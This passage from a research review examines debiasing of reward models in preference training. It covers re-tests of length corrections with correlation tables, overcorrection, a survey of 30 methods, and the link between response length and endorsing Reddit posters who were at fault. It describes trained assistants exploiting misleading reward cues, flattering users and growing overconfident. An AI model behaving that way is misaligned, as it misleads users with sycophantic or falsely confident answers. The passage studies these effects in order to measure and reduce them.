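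The proof also depends on the test responses coming from a source other than the base model. If they come from the base model and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to responses with high rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable if the trained assistant writes responses that the base model almost never produces.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a typical fixed test. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of a share of the training responses, such as 40%. They then added the phrase to the rejected responses in a test set and measured how much accuracy the reward model lost. A small loss shows that the reward model resists this phrase, but not whether an assistant trained with that model would flatter users in other words or become more confident.

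*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects five cues together, which leaves fewer cues to exploit. But a fixed test of all five has the same limitation.

A second theorem states that developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the assistant's own responses with and without the correction and measuring the average change in true quality and in every other misleading cue. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes, but they are hard to measure in practice. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who measured quality only by MMLU would have missed the loss of accuracy on open questions. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if the assistant becomes more confident when wrong and less confident when right.

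### Published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all responses, then subtracts it from the reward. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations.

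The test used best-of-$N$ selection, with 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. This second correlation is the relevant one for best-of-$N$ selection, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

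The next table gives the within-prompt correlations and how often AlpacaEval's length-controlled judge preferred the responses selected after each correction to those selected before it. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | After direction removal | Win rate with curve | Win rate with direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
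| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve overcorrected all three Skywork models, making them favour shorter responses. On school mathematics, it instead left all five reward models favouring longer responses. It also lowered the accuracy of the solutions selected by AllenAI-Llama-8B from 71.5% to 67.9%.

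Direction removal did better overall, but it had an advantage in this test because it learns its direction from long and short responses to the same prompt, which matches how the test measures length bias. Fein and Lamparth also developed that method themselves. The researchers used the curve at one fixed strength, so a weaker version might have avoided the overcorrection. Most of the changes in win rate are small. The re-test shows that a correction can succeed on one measure of length bias and fail on another. It measured no cue other than length, so it is not evidence of substitution.

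*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found overcorrection in the outputs of a trained model. The uncorrected reward favoured short responses, and training on it shortened responses by 35%. As the researchers strengthened the correction, the change in length became −4%, then +13%, then +34%. At full strength, some responses reached the length limit. The corrected reward favoured shorter responses among correct solutions and longer ones among incorrect solutions. An intermediate strength would have kept length almost constant, but the researchers could find it only by training the model and measuring its responses.

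### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that try to reduce bias in preference training. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a cue without side effects. In five works, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from the re-test above. Another twelve reported better results after training or selection but did not track a full set of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not isolate how the correction affected the quality of the assistant's responses. *Patterning in Practice* is among them because it tested only reward models. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained assistant's outputs.

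These figures describe missing measurements, so they do not mean that 30 methods failed. A method that worked perfectly would be counted among the 30 if its developers had measured only quality and the targeted cue.

Several of the surveyed methods change the training pairs, so they are more relevant to debiased datasets than the GRPO experiment. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) balanced length in the training data, and their reward model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The assistant's average response length fell from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after PPO. A GPT-4o judge preferred the post-PPO responses in 25% of comparisons and the rival responses in 45%. Balancing did harm in this case, but the researchers tracked no other cue, so they could not tell whether it had overcorrected for length or strengthened another cue.

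Other changes to the pairs had better results. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added counterfactual pairs, which raised the assistant's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% while making its responses shorter. The neutral pairs in *RRM* raised the same measure from 33.5% to 52.5%, also with shorter responses. These gains are much larger than the changes in the re-test, so it is unlikely that every debiasing method does as much harm as good. The higher win rates could still hide a rise in confidence or flattery, especially if the judge favors those cues.

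Crome came closest to tracking several cues after training on debiased pairs. Its length-controlled win rate was 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary reward model, and its responses were about 4% shorter. In a separate best-of-$N$ test, it selected refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often. Its developers checked length and sycophancy in the training pairs, but not confidence or sycophancy in the assistant's responses.

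### Length and endorsement in personal advice

Correcting length could also affect sycophancy if agreeable and critical responses tend to differ in length. Lamparth and colleagues examined this in data that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had collected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had marked whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour.

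After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), plausibly because telling someone they were wrong usually requires an explanation. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement even if the reward model does not itself score endorsement higher.

The researchers also had a separate verdict from each model on whether the author was at fault. Verdicts that excused the author were not reliably associated with the length of the advice (estimate −15.0 characters, interval −30.3 to 0.3). The verdict and the judge's label agreed on only 72.1% of responses. The link between length and sycophancy therefore depends on how researchers measure sycophancy.

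By contrast, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant optimized to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other, so discouraging length might reduce sycophancy in that setting. The GRPO experiment showed no clear change in either direction, but it tested whether the model abandoned factual answers, not whether it endorsed people's behaviour. None of these studies tested personal advice from an assistant trained with a length correction.

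### What a convincing study would report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers use the corrected reward in best-of-$N$ selection or a short training run, then examine the responses. Their recommendations and the weaknesses of the existing experiments suggest these measurements:

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Length, confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals in the assistant's responses, with and without the correction | Whether another cue changed |
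| Accuracy on open questions, graded independently of the reward model | Whether the responses became better or worse |
| The link between reward and length among responses to the same prompt | Whether the correction works where training compares responses |
| Results for several strengths of the correction | Whether a harmful correction was too strong or removed useful information at any strength |
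| The spread of reward scores before and after | Whether the correction also changed how hard training pushes |
| Results for at least two base models from different families | Whether the outcome depends on the base model |
| Results with labels from people and from an LLM judge | Whether the outcome depends on who labelled the data |

The spread of scores matters because halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. Without knowing the spread, readers could mistake weaker training for less bias.

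Researchers should also report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.

A study of debiased pairs also needs a comparison model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs, as in the tests of *RewardExplainer*. Training both models with several random seeds would show whether they differ by more than the normal variation between runs.
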